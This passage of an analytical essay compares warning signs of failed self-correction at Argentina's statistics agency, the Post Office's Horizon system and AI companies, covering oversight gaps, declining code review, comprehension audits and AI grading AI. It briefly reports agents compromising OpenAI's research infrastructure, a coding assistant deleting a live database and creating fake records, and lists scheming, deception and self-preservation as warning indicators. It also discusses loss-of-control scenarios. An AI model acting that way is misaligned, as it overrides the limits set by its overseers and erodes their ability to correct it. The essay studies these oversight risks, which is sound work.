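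Some of the ways people used to help one another are also disappearing. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them. This saves time, but the people who answered the questions presumably get less practice, and the company would need their help again if it ever had to work without agents.

### The oversight gap

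Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, offer a framework for judging whether human control is keeping up. Oversight, as they define it, means understanding the research process and using that understanding to control it, for example by reviewing AI-written code for errors. They distinguish how much oversight the process needs, how much the company could provide (its capacity) and how much it achieves. The oversight gap is the difference between what the process needs and what it gets. In an invented example, measured in hours of review a week:

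| | Before agents | With agents |
|---|---|---|
| Needed | 300 | 900 |
| Capacity | 400 | 500 |
| Achieved | 240 | 350 |
| Gap | 60 | 550 |

The agents save the staff time, so the staff can and do review more. The gap still grows ninefold because the agents produce far more work that needs reviewing. The company also never uses its full review capacity. Chan and colleagues mention cost and negligence as possible reasons.

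The gap could also shrink. AI systems may come to make fewer mistakes than people. They also leave detailed logs, and a company can monitor them continuously, which staff would not accept. Chan and colleagues compare this to high-level programming languages. Programmers stopped writing instructions for the processor by hand, and their software still does roughly what they intend.

The amount of oversight a process needs is the hardest quantity to measure, because it depends on how much speed a company should give up for safety. Chan and colleagues therefore track whether the need is rising or falling rather than estimating its level.

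### Which measures give early warning

They propose 14 metrics, four of which bear directly on whether people can still correct the work:

| Metric | How a company would collect it | Main weakness | Likely timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's part in high-stakes decisions | A short survey whenever staff approve something like a large training run | Staff may understate AI's part | Leading |
| Researchers' time | Software that sorts what they do on screen | An hour of review may be careful or careless | Leading |
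| Number of researchers | Staff records for each team | Hiring depends on many other things | Lagging |
| Defects that escape review | Tracing a sample of AI's work after its release | Somebody has to find the defect | Lagging |

The last column is an inference about which measures would change before bad work starts getting through. The only measure Chan and colleagues call a leading indicator is AI's scores on research tests, and they mean a leading indicator of automation rather than of bad work getting through. Bodkin and colleagues call those same scores a lagging indicator.

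The survey on decisions would ask, for instance, whether AI proposed the options, whether people adopted its recommendation largely unchanged, and what oversight they exercised. A company could see people deferring more to AI well before a decision went wrong. Time spent on review should also fall before errors come to light, but a company would have to compare that time with output. Someone who still reviews for an hour a day but covers five times as much code is reading less carefully.

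The number of researchers could mislead in the other direction. Chan and colleagues expect human work to become more valuable before full automation, since people would still do whatever AI can't. A company might keep hiring until shortly before it needed hardly anyone, so a stable headcount is weak evidence that it will still need those people later.

Escaped defects come closest to measuring the gap directly, but a simple count of recorded defects can fall as oversight gets worse. Suppose 1,000 AI-written changes contain 50 defects. Reviewers catch 30, and users later find half of the other 20, so the company records 40. If the reviewers hurry and catch only 10, users find half of the other 40, and the company records 30. The count has fallen even though twice as many defects escaped review. The share of recorded defects that users found shows the problem, because it has risen from 25%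 to 67%. Chan and colleagues therefore want companies to record when each defect was found and how serious it was.

### Fewer comments on more code

These records are private, but open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, offer a public substitute. To change such a project, a programmer submits a pull request, which is a proposed set of changes. Others can comment on individual lines before someone merges it. Bodkin and colleagues compared pull requests from January to March 2024, before coding agents were common, with those from October 2025 to June 2026, using 2,135 AI-related repositories belonging to 224 organisations. Programmers merged between 54,000 and 162,000 requests in each quarter.

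The team identified AI involvement from traces such as the signatures some coding tools leave. By the end, about 17% of requests had such a trace. The true share must be higher, because many tools leave no trace.

| Merged pull requests | Early 2024 | October 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by another person, no AI detected | 77–78% | 82% | 79% |
| Reviewed by another person, AI detected | – | 71% | 71% |
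| Comments per 1,000 lines, no AI detected | 3.96 | 2.86 | 1.82 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, AI detected | – | 2.19 | 1.44 |

Reviewers still formally reviewed about four in five requests without detected AI, but they wrote less than half as many comments for the same amount of code. A manager who tracked only the share of requests reviewed would have seen no problem. The lower review rate for AI-assisted requests may not mean much, because it disappears after weighting projects by their number of regular contributors.

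The table leaves out 42 accounts that merged at least 300 requests in a single quarter, mostly with automated tools. People reviewed about half of these requests in early 2024 and 20% in June 2026. But in projects that were active throughout, people reviewed 44% in June 2026.

### What else could explain the fall

Much of the fall comes from longer changes. The monthly totals in the study are detailed enough to calculate comments per change as well as per line:

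| Reviewed requests, no AI detected | Early 2024 | June 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines per request | 366 | 603 | +65% |
| Comments per request | 1.45 | 1.10 | −24% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines | 3.96 | 1.82 | −54% |

If reviewers had kept writing 1.45 comments per request, the extra length alone would have reduced the rate to 2.4 comments per 1,000 lines, a fall of 39%. The fall matters less if the extra lines are automatically generated files or copied libraries, which the count includes and few people read line by line. But if they are new program logic, someone needs to read them, and they seem to be getting less review.

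The 24% drop in comments per request also has several possible causes. AI reviewers may point out small mistakes before a person looks, and the study counts neither their comments nor the general remarks that people write at the end of a review. The code may also have improved. A change in the mix of projects is less likely, because the rate fell almost as much in the 332 repositories that were active in every quarter, from 4.04 to 2.11.

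The timing also makes it less likely that coding agents alone caused the decline. In October 2025, only about 3% of requests showed any trace of AI, yet the rate for requests without detected AI had already fallen by 28%. Either much of the AI use went undetected or something else had started the decline.

Reviewers probably do pay somewhat less attention to each change, but the loss is smaller than the headline figure suggests. Bodkin and colleagues treat such figures as a reason to look more closely, not as proof that understanding has declined. The projects also differ from private research at companies like Anthropic and OpenAI, where agents do more of the work.

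### Comprehension audits

Even a thorough review record doesn't prove that anyone understands the code. Bodkin and colleagues propose testing understanding directly, much as Shen and Tamkin did when they quizzed their programmers without letting them use AI. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of work, such as a change to how the company trains its models, and studies it without telling the team. The team is then called at short notice to a meeting of about ninety minutes, where its members have to explain what they built, why they built it that way and how it could fail.

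They may use AI to find and display files but not to answer questions. At least one of them must be able to explain each important aspect. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the whole industry understands this poorly.

If the team fails, the company would have to pause any release that depends on the work until the team can show that it understands the work. A unit that fails repeatedly would lose its authority to release anything. Individuals would face no punishment, which should give them less reason to hide what they don't know.

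In a fictional example that Bodkin and colleagues had an AI model draft, a team has built a program that ranks experimental models and promotes the best one. The team lead explains the design well and says the program leaves unfinished runs out of the ranking. An auditor asks to see where, and they find that the program instead gives those runs the median score of the finished ones, so a crashed run could win. Every change had been reviewed on time, and all the automated tests had passed.

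No AI company is known to have tried these audits. Teams could cram for them, and auditors who depend on a company for access or income might hesitate to fail it. Bodkin and colleagues argue that the short notice and unscripted follow-up questions address cramming. Their response on independence is weaker, and they admit that there are few qualified auditors and that most rely on companies' voluntary cooperation. The time required is a weak objection, at least to a trial, since they estimate that a pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's.

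### How many audits it takes

Auditors can't examine everything, so they need to know how large a sample would reveal a widespread problem. Suppose a share f of all work would fail an audit. A randomly chosen piece passes with probability 1−f. If the pieces are independent, all n of them pass with probability (1−f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one failure is therefore 1−(1−f)ⁿ. Setting this equal to a desired probability p and solving for n gives

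n = ln(1−p) / ln(1−f),

rounded up to a whole number. If a quarter of the work would fail and the auditors want a 99% chance of catching at least one failure, then n = ln(0.01)/ln(0.75) = 16.01. They need 17 audits, because 16 would fall just short of 99%. Other failure rates give:

| Share that would fail | Audits for a 90% chance | Audits for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 45 | 90 |
| 10% | 22 | 44 |
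| 25% | 9 | 17 |

The formula assumes that an auditor always recognises a failure. If auditors recognise only 60% of failures, a true failure rate of 25% looks like 15%, and they need 29 audits instead of 17.

One failure is also weak evidence of how common failures are. If only 5% of the work would fail, 17 audits would still find at least one failure 58% of the time. Even if all 17 teams pass, the failure rate could easily be 10%, because at that rate all 17 would pass about one time in six. A company should therefore respond to a single failure with more audits, and track the share of random audits that fail from year to year.

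### AI grading AI

Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another instance of Claude graded the sessions, counting one as a success if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing correction. A session with a mistake that neither the user nor the grader notices therefore counts as a success, and the score could rise because users stop checking.

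OpenAI also uses an AI grader, but counts only tasks whose real outcome it can establish. This makes its figures more trustworthy, but excludes the tasks whose results are hardest to verify, where human judgement would matter most.

An AI grader that resembles the AI it grades is likely to make some of the same mistakes. Suppose the AI succeeds at 80 of 100 tasks, and the grader passes all 80. If the grader also passes 4 of the 20 failures, the reported success rate is 84%. If it passes 12 of them because it makes the same mistakes as the AI it grades, the reported rate is 92%.

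Published checks on these graders are limited. In one test, Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had taken an unhelpful detour. It asked various Claude models what they would have done next, and a separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, chose between the model's suggestion and the researcher's. The best model's suggestion won 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 51% for the best model in November 2025. To see whether the judge favoured AI, Anthropic repeated the test with 127 moments when the researcher had made a good choice, and the models won about 20% of the time.

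This shows that the judge doesn't always side with AI, but not how often it is right. Anthropic gives no figure for how often people who read the same sessions agreed with the judge.

Human ratings can also be biased. In March 2026, the median estimate among 130 of Anthropic's research staff was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, and cites evidence that developers can overestimate how much AI helps them. Benchmarks with fixed answers avoid rater bias, but the people who write the answers make mistakes too. Models' scores often level off below 100% because some questions are ambiguous or impossible to solve.

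The fifth warning sign is only partly visible, because AI companies still learn about errors from crashed training jobs, service failures and outside researchers. The sign would be much clearer if a company answered doubts about AI's work by citing only success rates assigned by its own AI.

### Whether AI reviews code better than people did

Human reviewers miss errors, so handing review to AI could improve it. At Anthropic, an automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change before it goes into the codebase. The company tested the reviewer on past code and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs that skilled engineers had missed and that had caused incidents on its website, claude.ai.

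Anthropic's test is good evidence for adding AI review to human review, but weak evidence for replacing human review with AI review. If people catch 60 of 100 bugs and AI catches a third of the remaining 40, the two together catch about 73. AI alone would catch those 13 plus an unknown number of the 60 that people caught. It would need to catch at least 47 of those 60 to match people, but the test included no bugs that people had caught, because those bugs never caused an incident.

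Bodkin and colleagues say companies shouldn't rely on AI review instead of human understanding until someone proves it is adequate. Nobody held human reviewers to that standard. It would be fairer to plant known errors in a sample of changes and compare how many are caught by people, by AI, and by the two working together.

Even if AI did better in that comparison, a company would still need people who understand the work well enough to notice a poor proxy. As with the polyp detectors, reliability is not enough, because an AI reviewer could approve flawless code that trains models toward the wrong target.

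### What outsiders have been able to check

Most figures on automated research come from the companies themselves. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic says it plans to give outside evaluators from several organisations access like that of its own risk assessment teams. One nonprofit, METR, has already spent about 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its staff, according to *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026).

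METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as a year earlier on well-specified tasks. It would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast, according to a summary by Globaia, and it roughly guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the speed-up. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic had said in August that AI made its research significantly faster, but probably not twice as fast. The two estimates don't contradict each other, because METR's is about how fast the models improve and Anthropic's is about how much AI speeds up its research.

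METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers move faster, which is a reasonable concern, but readers have to take METR's word for much of the assessment. Still, independent data on Anthropic have become less scarce, which is the opposite of the first warning sign.

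Other evidence suggests that correction still works. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. It shut down a service used for training, restored it with tighter restrictions and paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. In August it restricted work on one model, Astra, and the computing power going to Astra-class models fell by 59% in a week. Work on other models took up about 85% of the freed computing power. OpenAI could limit a risky model quickly, but doing so hardly reduced total training in the workloads it analysed.

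The companies are also arguing about a proxy before anyone has adopted it, whereas nobody in charge at the Post Office had this argument about Horizon until the system had already ruined people's lives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Companies would not pass a limit until they could understand and monitor AI well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic that the measure does not account for reinforcement learning, the next stage. Kaplan considers loss an excellent research tool, but thinks it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit and that a complete scheme for pacing AI would have to reduce them.

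### Facts for comparison, 2024 to 2026

| | AI companies |
|---|---|
| Sign visible | Possibly fewer people able to judge the work; AI grades AI's work, but other evidence remains |
| When | Comments on open-source code had fallen by October 2025; companies reported AI-graded success rates in 2026 |
| Who held the data | The companies, with limited access for METR; the open-source review records are public |
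| Time until acknowledgement | Not applicable so far: Anthropic openly calls human review a bottleneck, and nobody has shown that a company has lost the ability to correct its research |
| Correction | Partial: OpenAI tightened its controls in 2026 and Anthropic plans to admit more outside evaluators, but no company is known to test whether its staff understand AI's work |

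## What the cases have in common and where they differ

Two of the six cases, the US statistical agencies and the AI companies, have shown warning signs but no proven failure, so nobody can yet say whether the signs were accurate. The other four allow a rough comparison. Horizon has two rows in the table because its two signs appeared 15 years apart, and endoscopists and pilots have one row each. The last column compares when the sign appeared with when the failure began.

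| Case and sign | Sign first visible | Failure acknowledged | Lag | Outcome | Timing of the sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argentina: less independent data | January 2007 | January 2016 | 9 years | Corrected by November 2016 | Coincided |
| Horizon: disputes settled by its own records | 2000 inside, 2009 in public | December 2019 | 19 years, or 10 from 2009 | Most convictions quashed by 2024; redress unfinished | Coincided |
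| Horizon: high exit cost | 2015 | December 2019 | 4 years | Unfinished: still in use | Lagged |
| Impact factor: failing reforms | 2019 | 2012 | 15 years from Seglen's 1997 article | Unfinished: partial reform | Lagged |
| Polish endoscopists: possible loss of skill | Early 2022 | August 2025, cause disputed | About 3½ years | Unfinished: no correction shown | Coincided, if AI was the cause |
| Airline pilots: loss of skill | 2010, start unknown | January 2013 | Unknown; 3 years from the 2010 tests | Unfinished: new training rules | Unknown |
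| US statistics: less independent data | Before 2015 | No failure shown | – | Unfinished | Too early to tell |
| AI companies: possibly fewer people able to judge the work | October 2025 | No failure shown | – | Unfinished | Too early to tell |

### Late for the failure, early for its acknowledgement

No sign clearly appeared before the failure it pointed to. INDEC's figures went wrong almost as soon as the government dismissed the people who calculated them, and Horizon's false shortfalls began in the same year as the Post Office's circular way of settling disputes. Anyone watching for these signs would have had no time to prevent the first false number. But they would have had nine years' notice in Argentina, and 19 inside the Post Office, that the institution would defend its numbers for a long time. This notice is closer to the five signs' purpose, because they concern the ability to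 correct drift rather than the drift itself.

The lags measure different delays, so an average would mean little. For most of its nine years, Argentina had good evidence but was unwilling to act on it. Most of the endoscopists' three and a half years was probably spent analysing and publishing the data. The impact factor's lag is counted from a critic's article, because the organised reforms began only after many people had acknowledged the problem. For the same reason, repeated failure of reform will usually be a late warning sign.

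The time between acknowledgement and correction also varied widely. Argentina's new government repaired the index within ten months of admitting it was unreliable. The Act that quashed most Horizon convictions became law on 24 May 2024, according to Mayer Brown, almost four and a half years after the High Court ruling. Many promotion committees still use the impact factor 14 years after DORA. The number of people who have to agree may matter more than how obvious the fault is, since the Argentine government controlled INDEC but nobody controls all the world's promotion committees.

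### What came before the corrections

Evidence from outside the disputed measure existed for years before both of the large corrections. Argentina had online prices and a city index, and the Horizon claimants had Fujitsu's error logs. That evidence was clearly not enough. Each correction came shortly after a change in who had power over the institution. In Argentina the change came from an election, and at the Post Office it came from a lawsuit big enough to get the logs released.

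The choice of cases partly guarantees this pattern, because nobody can write a case study of a failure if no outside evidence of it survives. There are also only two corrections. Even if outside evidence came before only half of all corrections, two chosen at random would both follow such evidence a quarter of the time.

The table can't show whether systems usually become harder to abandon late, because only Horizon provides evidence on this. The endoscopists in the Norwegian trial, by contrast, simply stopped using their AI.

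Several signs appeared together in the worst case, Horizon. The Post Office withheld data, used Horizon's records to settle disputes and then struggled to leave the system, possibly because few people still understood the code. In the case of the impact factor, failed reforms are almost the only sign. However, a public inquiry and several court cases have exposed the Post Office's internal documents, so Horizon may look worse partly because people have investigated it more thoroughly.

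All six cases were also chosen because somebody had already documented a problem or a worrying trend. Without a comparison group of ordinary institutions, nobody can calculate a noise-to-signal ratio for any of the signs.

### How the signs could reinforce one another

If fewer people can do a task, there are fewer credible critics of the automated system, and its own figures become harder to dispute. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, models a loop of this kind. Institutions delegate decisions to AI, their staff become less able to challenge its recommendations, and the institutions then delegate more. If C is the capacity to challenge AI and D is the share of decisions delegated, then

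C(t+1) = C(t) × [1 − 0.08·D(t) − 0.09·U(t)],

where t counts years and U is 1 when the capacity goes unused and 0 otherwise. With full delegation and no use, capacity falls by 17% a year and halves in under four years. With half the decisions delegated and the remaining capacity in use, it falls by 4% a year and takes 17 years to halve.

In Sahoo's simulations, the loss becomes irreversible after 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with common safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. Much of this result comes from the equation, which has no term for training or practice, so capacity can fall or stay level but never rise. INDEC's recovery, with the help of returning staff, is a small counterexample. Sahoo also takes the two rates of loss from research on organisations and skills, not from governments that have delegated their decisions to AI.

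The cases give little support to the idea that lost skill leads to fewer credible critics. Subpostmasters knew how to count cash, and Misra's expert witness knew how software fails. Courts disbelieved them mainly because they lacked the logs. The AI companies fit the idea better, since reviewers are writing fewer comments on code while AI grades more of the work. But the growing use of agents alone could explain both trends.

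The cases give better evidence that scarce data and circular disputes reinforce each other. Juries without Horizon's logs had little evidence except its figures. In Argentina, a circular dispute also made data scarcer, because fines based on INDEC's own reports led most private economists to stop publishing.

Lost skill can plausibly make leaving harder, as Horizon's outdated code suggests. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) adds that the loss may begin before AI can do the work, because students and employers who expect AI to take over a job have less reason to invest in the skills for it. None of the six cases tests this.

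The failed campaigns against the impact factor have so far led researchers to collect more evidence, as they now check individual committees' criteria. A successful reform, however, can make data scarcer. *Preconditions of gradual disempowerment*, a 2026 essay, discusses the American school law that replaced No Child Left Behind and relaxed its test-based accountability. The old law had well-known flaws, but the essay cites the Harvard researcher Thomas Kane's view that weakening it also switched off an early warning system. People who drop a drifting proxy may therefore need another source of data, even if they no longer reward anyone for the results.

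The essay mainly argues that Sahoo and Kulveit et al. both assume too healthy a starting point. It notes that the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19% in 2017 to 28% in 2023. Literacy is only a rough guide to whether a society can correct its mistakes. Still, in the cases of Argentina, the impact factor and Horizon, correction stalled for years even though AI played no part.

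Institutions could in principle keep one another in check, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that the connections between them can just as easily spread a failure. Both happened at the Post Office, where managers cited convictions in the criminal courts as proof that Horizon was reliable, and other courts later exposed the faults and quashed some of those convictions.

### Whether people would react

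Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out the public's reaction. The paper criticises Kulveit and colleagues' scenario and one by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which harms such as manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption build up until society collapses. In Jedlička's view, both scenarios include feedback that worsens the risks but none that limits them. They treat people as onlookers, although English textile workers smashed power looms in 1811 and 1812, and screenwriters have used strikes and bargaining to win rules on AI.

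Jedlička describes several ways reactions to AI could change the course of events. People act on their beliefs about AI, true or false, just as a false rumour can ruin a sound bank. Groups that gain from AI and groups that lose from it may organise against each other. Countries with different laws will adopt it at different speeds. The mere expectation of very advanced AI could provoke a reaction strong enough to redirect its development, which Jedlička calls a social singularity.

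If countries adopted AI at different speeds, correction would be easier in one respect. A country that kept its old methods could serve as a comparison, much as Cavallo used four other countries to check his price index. But Kulveit and colleagues warn that countries that limit AI may lose economic power to those that don't.

They also address why people might fail to stop the process. Companies that profit from replacing workers can spend those profits on influencing policy and public opinion. Governments with AI-run security services could put down protests that would once have forced them to give way. This explains why a reaction might fail, but not why people wouldn't react at all. Jedlička acknowledges that they cover the possibility of revolt, but thinks they treat it as a side issue.

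*Memetic Capture* (2026) gives a more radical answer. Culture shapes what people want, so if AI changes the culture, people may come to want the result and never feel they have lost anything. This could happen, but it is hard to test, because people's silence would count as evidence for it. This explanation also doesn't fit the older cases in the table, where subpostmasters, Argentine economists and many academics objected for years.

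Some evidence suggests that people react more to sudden losses than to slow ones. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) studies the #Keep4o protests, in which users objected to the withdrawal of an AI model. It cites earlier experiments in which people often resisted a restriction more strongly when it was an open, coercive threat than when it arose passively. A slow loss of skill or data may therefore provoke less resistance than Jedlička expects. The #Keep4o users also wanted to keep an AI system, so public anger won't always favour human control.

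A backlash can also delay a project without stopping it. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) gives two examples, China's Green Dam software in 2009 and Microsoft's Recall feature for Windows 11. Public anger over privacy postponed both significantly, but both came back in modified forms. These cases count as correction only if the changes fixed what people had objected to.

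Insiders may have reasons to avoid examining a problem. *Gradual disempowerment shell games and flinches*, by *Gradual Disempowerment*'s lead author, argues that it isn't in AI companies' interest for their researchers to engage too deeply with the subject. Ismay's warning about an independent review of Horizon reflected a similar conflict of interest.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* is more optimistic. It argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand it, and that the few people who run the leading states and AI companies have strong reasons to keep control. If AI is well aligned, they could also ask it for honest warnings. The post also suggests how this could fail, since customers may prefer AI that flatters them and companies may stop offering the honest kind. In the comments, a defender of the gradual account noted that Britain still collects taxes in the king's name,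 although he has little say in how the government spends them. Another commenter answered that kings did not lose their power quietly, since Charles I and Louis XVI both resisted and were executed. That fits Jedlička's expectation of conflict, but it also shows that resistance can fail.

The cases support Jedlička's claim that people react, but they also show that reactions can take a very long time to work. The public had heard about Horizon's problems for ten years before the High Court ruled. Jedlička also concedes that past societies' success at correcting themselves may not carry over to AI, because we mainly see the societies that survived. Jedlička doesn't say when a reaction would be strong enough, so the paper gives good reason to doubt that a decline would be smooth, but not to expect a timely correction.

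### Whether AI moves too fast for slow signs

If acknowledging a failure takes nine or 19 years, a warning about AI could easily come too late. Forecasts differ greatly, but Kulveit and colleagues quote one from the researcher Andrew Critch, who in 2024 gave a 50% chance that people would gradually cede control to AI in a way that leads to extinction, with four fifths of that probability falling between 2030 and 2040. If a sign first appeared in December 2026, people would acknowledge the failure in December 2035 with Argentina's lag, in the middle of that period, and in 2045 with Horizon's, after it had ended.

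Sahoo's model leaves slightly more time. Its central estimate is 18 years until the loss becomes irreversible, so Argentina's lag would leave nine years for repairs, while Horizon's would exceed the whole period by a year. Neither calculation is strong evidence of the true deadline, since one rests on a single researcher's judgement and the other on assumed rates of decline. Delegation can also happen much faster than in Sahoo's model. Between March and August 2026, the share of Anthropic's research and development led by Claude rose from almost none to about a quarter. A survey taken each March would not have detected the rise until 2027.

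Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, describe the general problem as a gap between what AI can do and people's capacity to control it. Neither quantity has an agreed unit, so nobody can calculate the gap. Even when AI's capabilities grow faster than people's capacity to control it, the widening gap may be safe for a while if the safeguards started with a large margin. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone doesn't prove a permanent loss of control, because people may still be able to take decisions back.

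The objection from speed is a strong argument against waiting for official acknowledgement, but a weaker one against relying on the signs. Public repositories can show a change in code review within a quarter, and most of the long delays in Argentina and at the Post Office came after someone had good evidence. Institutions can also act fast, as OpenAI did when it restricted work on Astra. But OpenAI was responding to a danger it had recognised itself, which is easier than giving up a measure that makes the company look successful.

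AI might also speed up correction. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* describes a scenario in which millions of AI systems work on alignment at more than 100 times human speed while the slow decline is still under way. That would help only if people could tell whether the work was any good. If they relied on AI to grade it, that would be the fifth sign.

Slow signs may be most useful before a crisis, as a check on how well an institution could cope with one. A statistical agency that has lost a fifth of its staff, or a hospital whose doctors never work without AI, could fix that weakness now without knowing when a crisis will come.

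### What would count against the idea

If several societies showed all five signs and still corrected their measures easily, that would be strong evidence against the idea behind the signs. Researchers would have to define "easily" in advance, for instance as fixing a measure within two years of a proven failure, without a change of government or a court order.

A comparison of institutions could also test the warning signs. Suppose 20 institutions show four or five of the signs, 20 show none, and all 40 have a proven failure. If 14 of those without signs and 13 of those with signs repair theirs within two years, the signs are useless as a warning. If 14 of those without signs but only 4 of those with signs do, the signs are worth watching.

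Argentina shows that an attack on independent data doesn't always destroy the ability to correct permanently, and Horizon shows that some kinds of correction are possible even when leaving is difficult.

Supporters of the idea could explain away almost any evidence against it. They could say that a society that recovered had never lost the ability to correct proxy drift, or that one that seemed content had stopped noticing its failures. Researchers could prevent this only by publishing their definitions and deadlines in advance.

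## Which of the signs could be tracked now

Anyone publishing a definition and a deadline first needs something to count. In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, a study for the research institute RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) say that no widely accepted metrics exist for tracking how people lose the capacity to shape collective outcomes. Several groups have proposed metrics, but most measure what AI does rather than whether people can still correct it.

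### What the existing proposals measure

Kulveit and colleagues suggest separate metrics for the economy, culture and politics. They would track the share of company decisions and spending that AI directs, the share of widely consumed content that AI produces, and the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand the law. They admit that there is often no outside reference point for judging whether an economy, culture or political system still serves people. Most of these metrics also apply only where AI is involved, so measures of AI's share would not have detected Argentina's false price index or the problems with the Post Office's Horizon system.

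A public website, *Tracking AI Influence*, builds on the same idea by gathering metrics of AI's influence over important social functions, along with related news. One of Kulveit's co-authors collects news by hand in *gradual disempowerment monthly roundup*, including Albania's appointment of an AI system called Diella as a government minister. A collection like this can record events that nobody thought to define in advance, but it can't show whether such events are becoming more common or just attracting more attention.

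*AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), from the American think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, borrows a method from military intelligence. It lists seven kinds of AI behaviour to watch for: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, pursuit of the wrong goal in new situations, and gradual drift in behaviour. It defines warning levels from 0, where nobody has observed any of these, to 5, where control has broken down and corrective measures don't work. The paper doesn't give a current level, but the level must be at least 2 by its definitions, because it describes an AI coding assistant that deleted a live database in 2025 and created over 4,000 fake user records.

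All seven indicators measure AI's behaviour. None measures the "passive" loss of control that Tkeshelashvili and colleagues mention, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight. If AI behaved perfectly while everyone forgot how to check it, the level would be 0. Because the levels depend on what people have observed, the level would also be 0 if AI behaved badly and nobody noticed.

Moon and Boudreaux come closer to measuring people's own position. They ask which groups can decide an outcome, how small such a group can be, and who belongs to it. Suppose a panel of three decides benefit claims by majority, so that any two members can settle a case:

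| Panel | Deciding pairs | Only people | Only AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Two people, one AI | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| One person, two AIs | 3 | 0 | 1 |

The second panel still has a human majority, but in two of the three pairs that can decide the outcome, a person needs the AI's vote. The measure is precise, and it can show a change long before AI has a majority. However, it counts formal votes, so it treats a person who approves everything the AI recommends the same as one who reads every file.

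Moon and Boudreaux want organisations to track these groups for years, because no single change may look catastrophic. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) similarly warns that people may not detect small losses of control until they have given up authority, and suggests longitudinal studies. Moon and Boudreaux also recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which comes closest of all these proposals to measuring correction itself.

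### Why adoption figures are not enough

The main objection to many of these metrics, made in the short forum post *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment*, is that they don't separate uses of AI that strengthen people from uses that weaken them. If everyone used AI to write all their code, they would not necessarily lose anything important, and many would welcome the help.

Suppose two benefits offices each use AI for 90% of their decisions. Staff catch 17 of 20 planted errors in one office and 6 in the other. Adoption figures would be the same for both offices. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI in practice, likewise distinguishes disempowerment from deference. Someone can let an AI decide and still be able to take the decision back.

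This objection seems right, and it also applies to some of the figures from AI companies. For example, Claude leads a quarter of Anthropic's research and development. This figure measures how much work people have delegated, but not how well they could judge that work.

The post suggests that researchers could interview people who use AI in a particular job, or simply ask them whether they feel disempowered. Self-reports are easy to collect but not very reliable, since people can misjudge what AI does for them, as Anthropic's staff probably did when they estimated how much faster it made them. A formal measure of power, roughly the range of outcomes a person could bring about, can overrate people who don't know how to use the power they have. In the post's example, someone whose AI gives them a remote control for the universe isn't very powerful if they don't know what the buttons do.

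A better test is whether people can predict what the system will do. At the benefits offices, a researcher could ask caseworkers each year to predict the AI's decisions in 50 cases. If they get 45 right one year and 30 the next, they understand the system less well, even if they say otherwise in interviews.

The most direct way to detect rubber-stamping, where people approve AI decisions without really checking them, is to send reviewers cases they should reject and count how many they catch.

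### Testing the people who review

The ICO, Britain's data protection regulator, already worries about rubber-stamping. It gives the example of a hiring manager who weighs up a successful candidate's whole application but rejects another with a click because an automated process gave a low score. In its audit guidance, the ICO expects organisations to log each time a reviewer overrides the AI, and why. The ICO's *Human review* also suggests "mystery shopping", in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading information to check that their input is meaningful.

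An override log is hard to interpret without such a test. Reviewers will override 2% of decisions if the AI is wrong 2% of the time and they catch every error, or if it is wrong 10% of the time and they catch only a fifth of the errors. Planted cases can distinguish these two situations because the tester knows which cases are wrong.

Airports have used the method for years. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a passenger's bag and records whether the security officer notices. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 1.2 million planted images shown to 728 officers at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through security. Officers who did better on the planted images also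 did better in the covert tests. Those who scored one standard deviation higher on the images had about one and a half times the odds of passing a covert test.

The images were easier to detect than real weapons, so an officer who catches 90% of the images will probably catch a smaller share of real weapons. The score is still useful for comparing officers or tracking changes over time.

It takes many planted cases to measure one person. Buser and colleagues use reliability, the share of the differences between scores that reflects real differences between people and not chance. If a test has reliability r, a test k times as long has reliability

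kr / [1 + (k−1)r].

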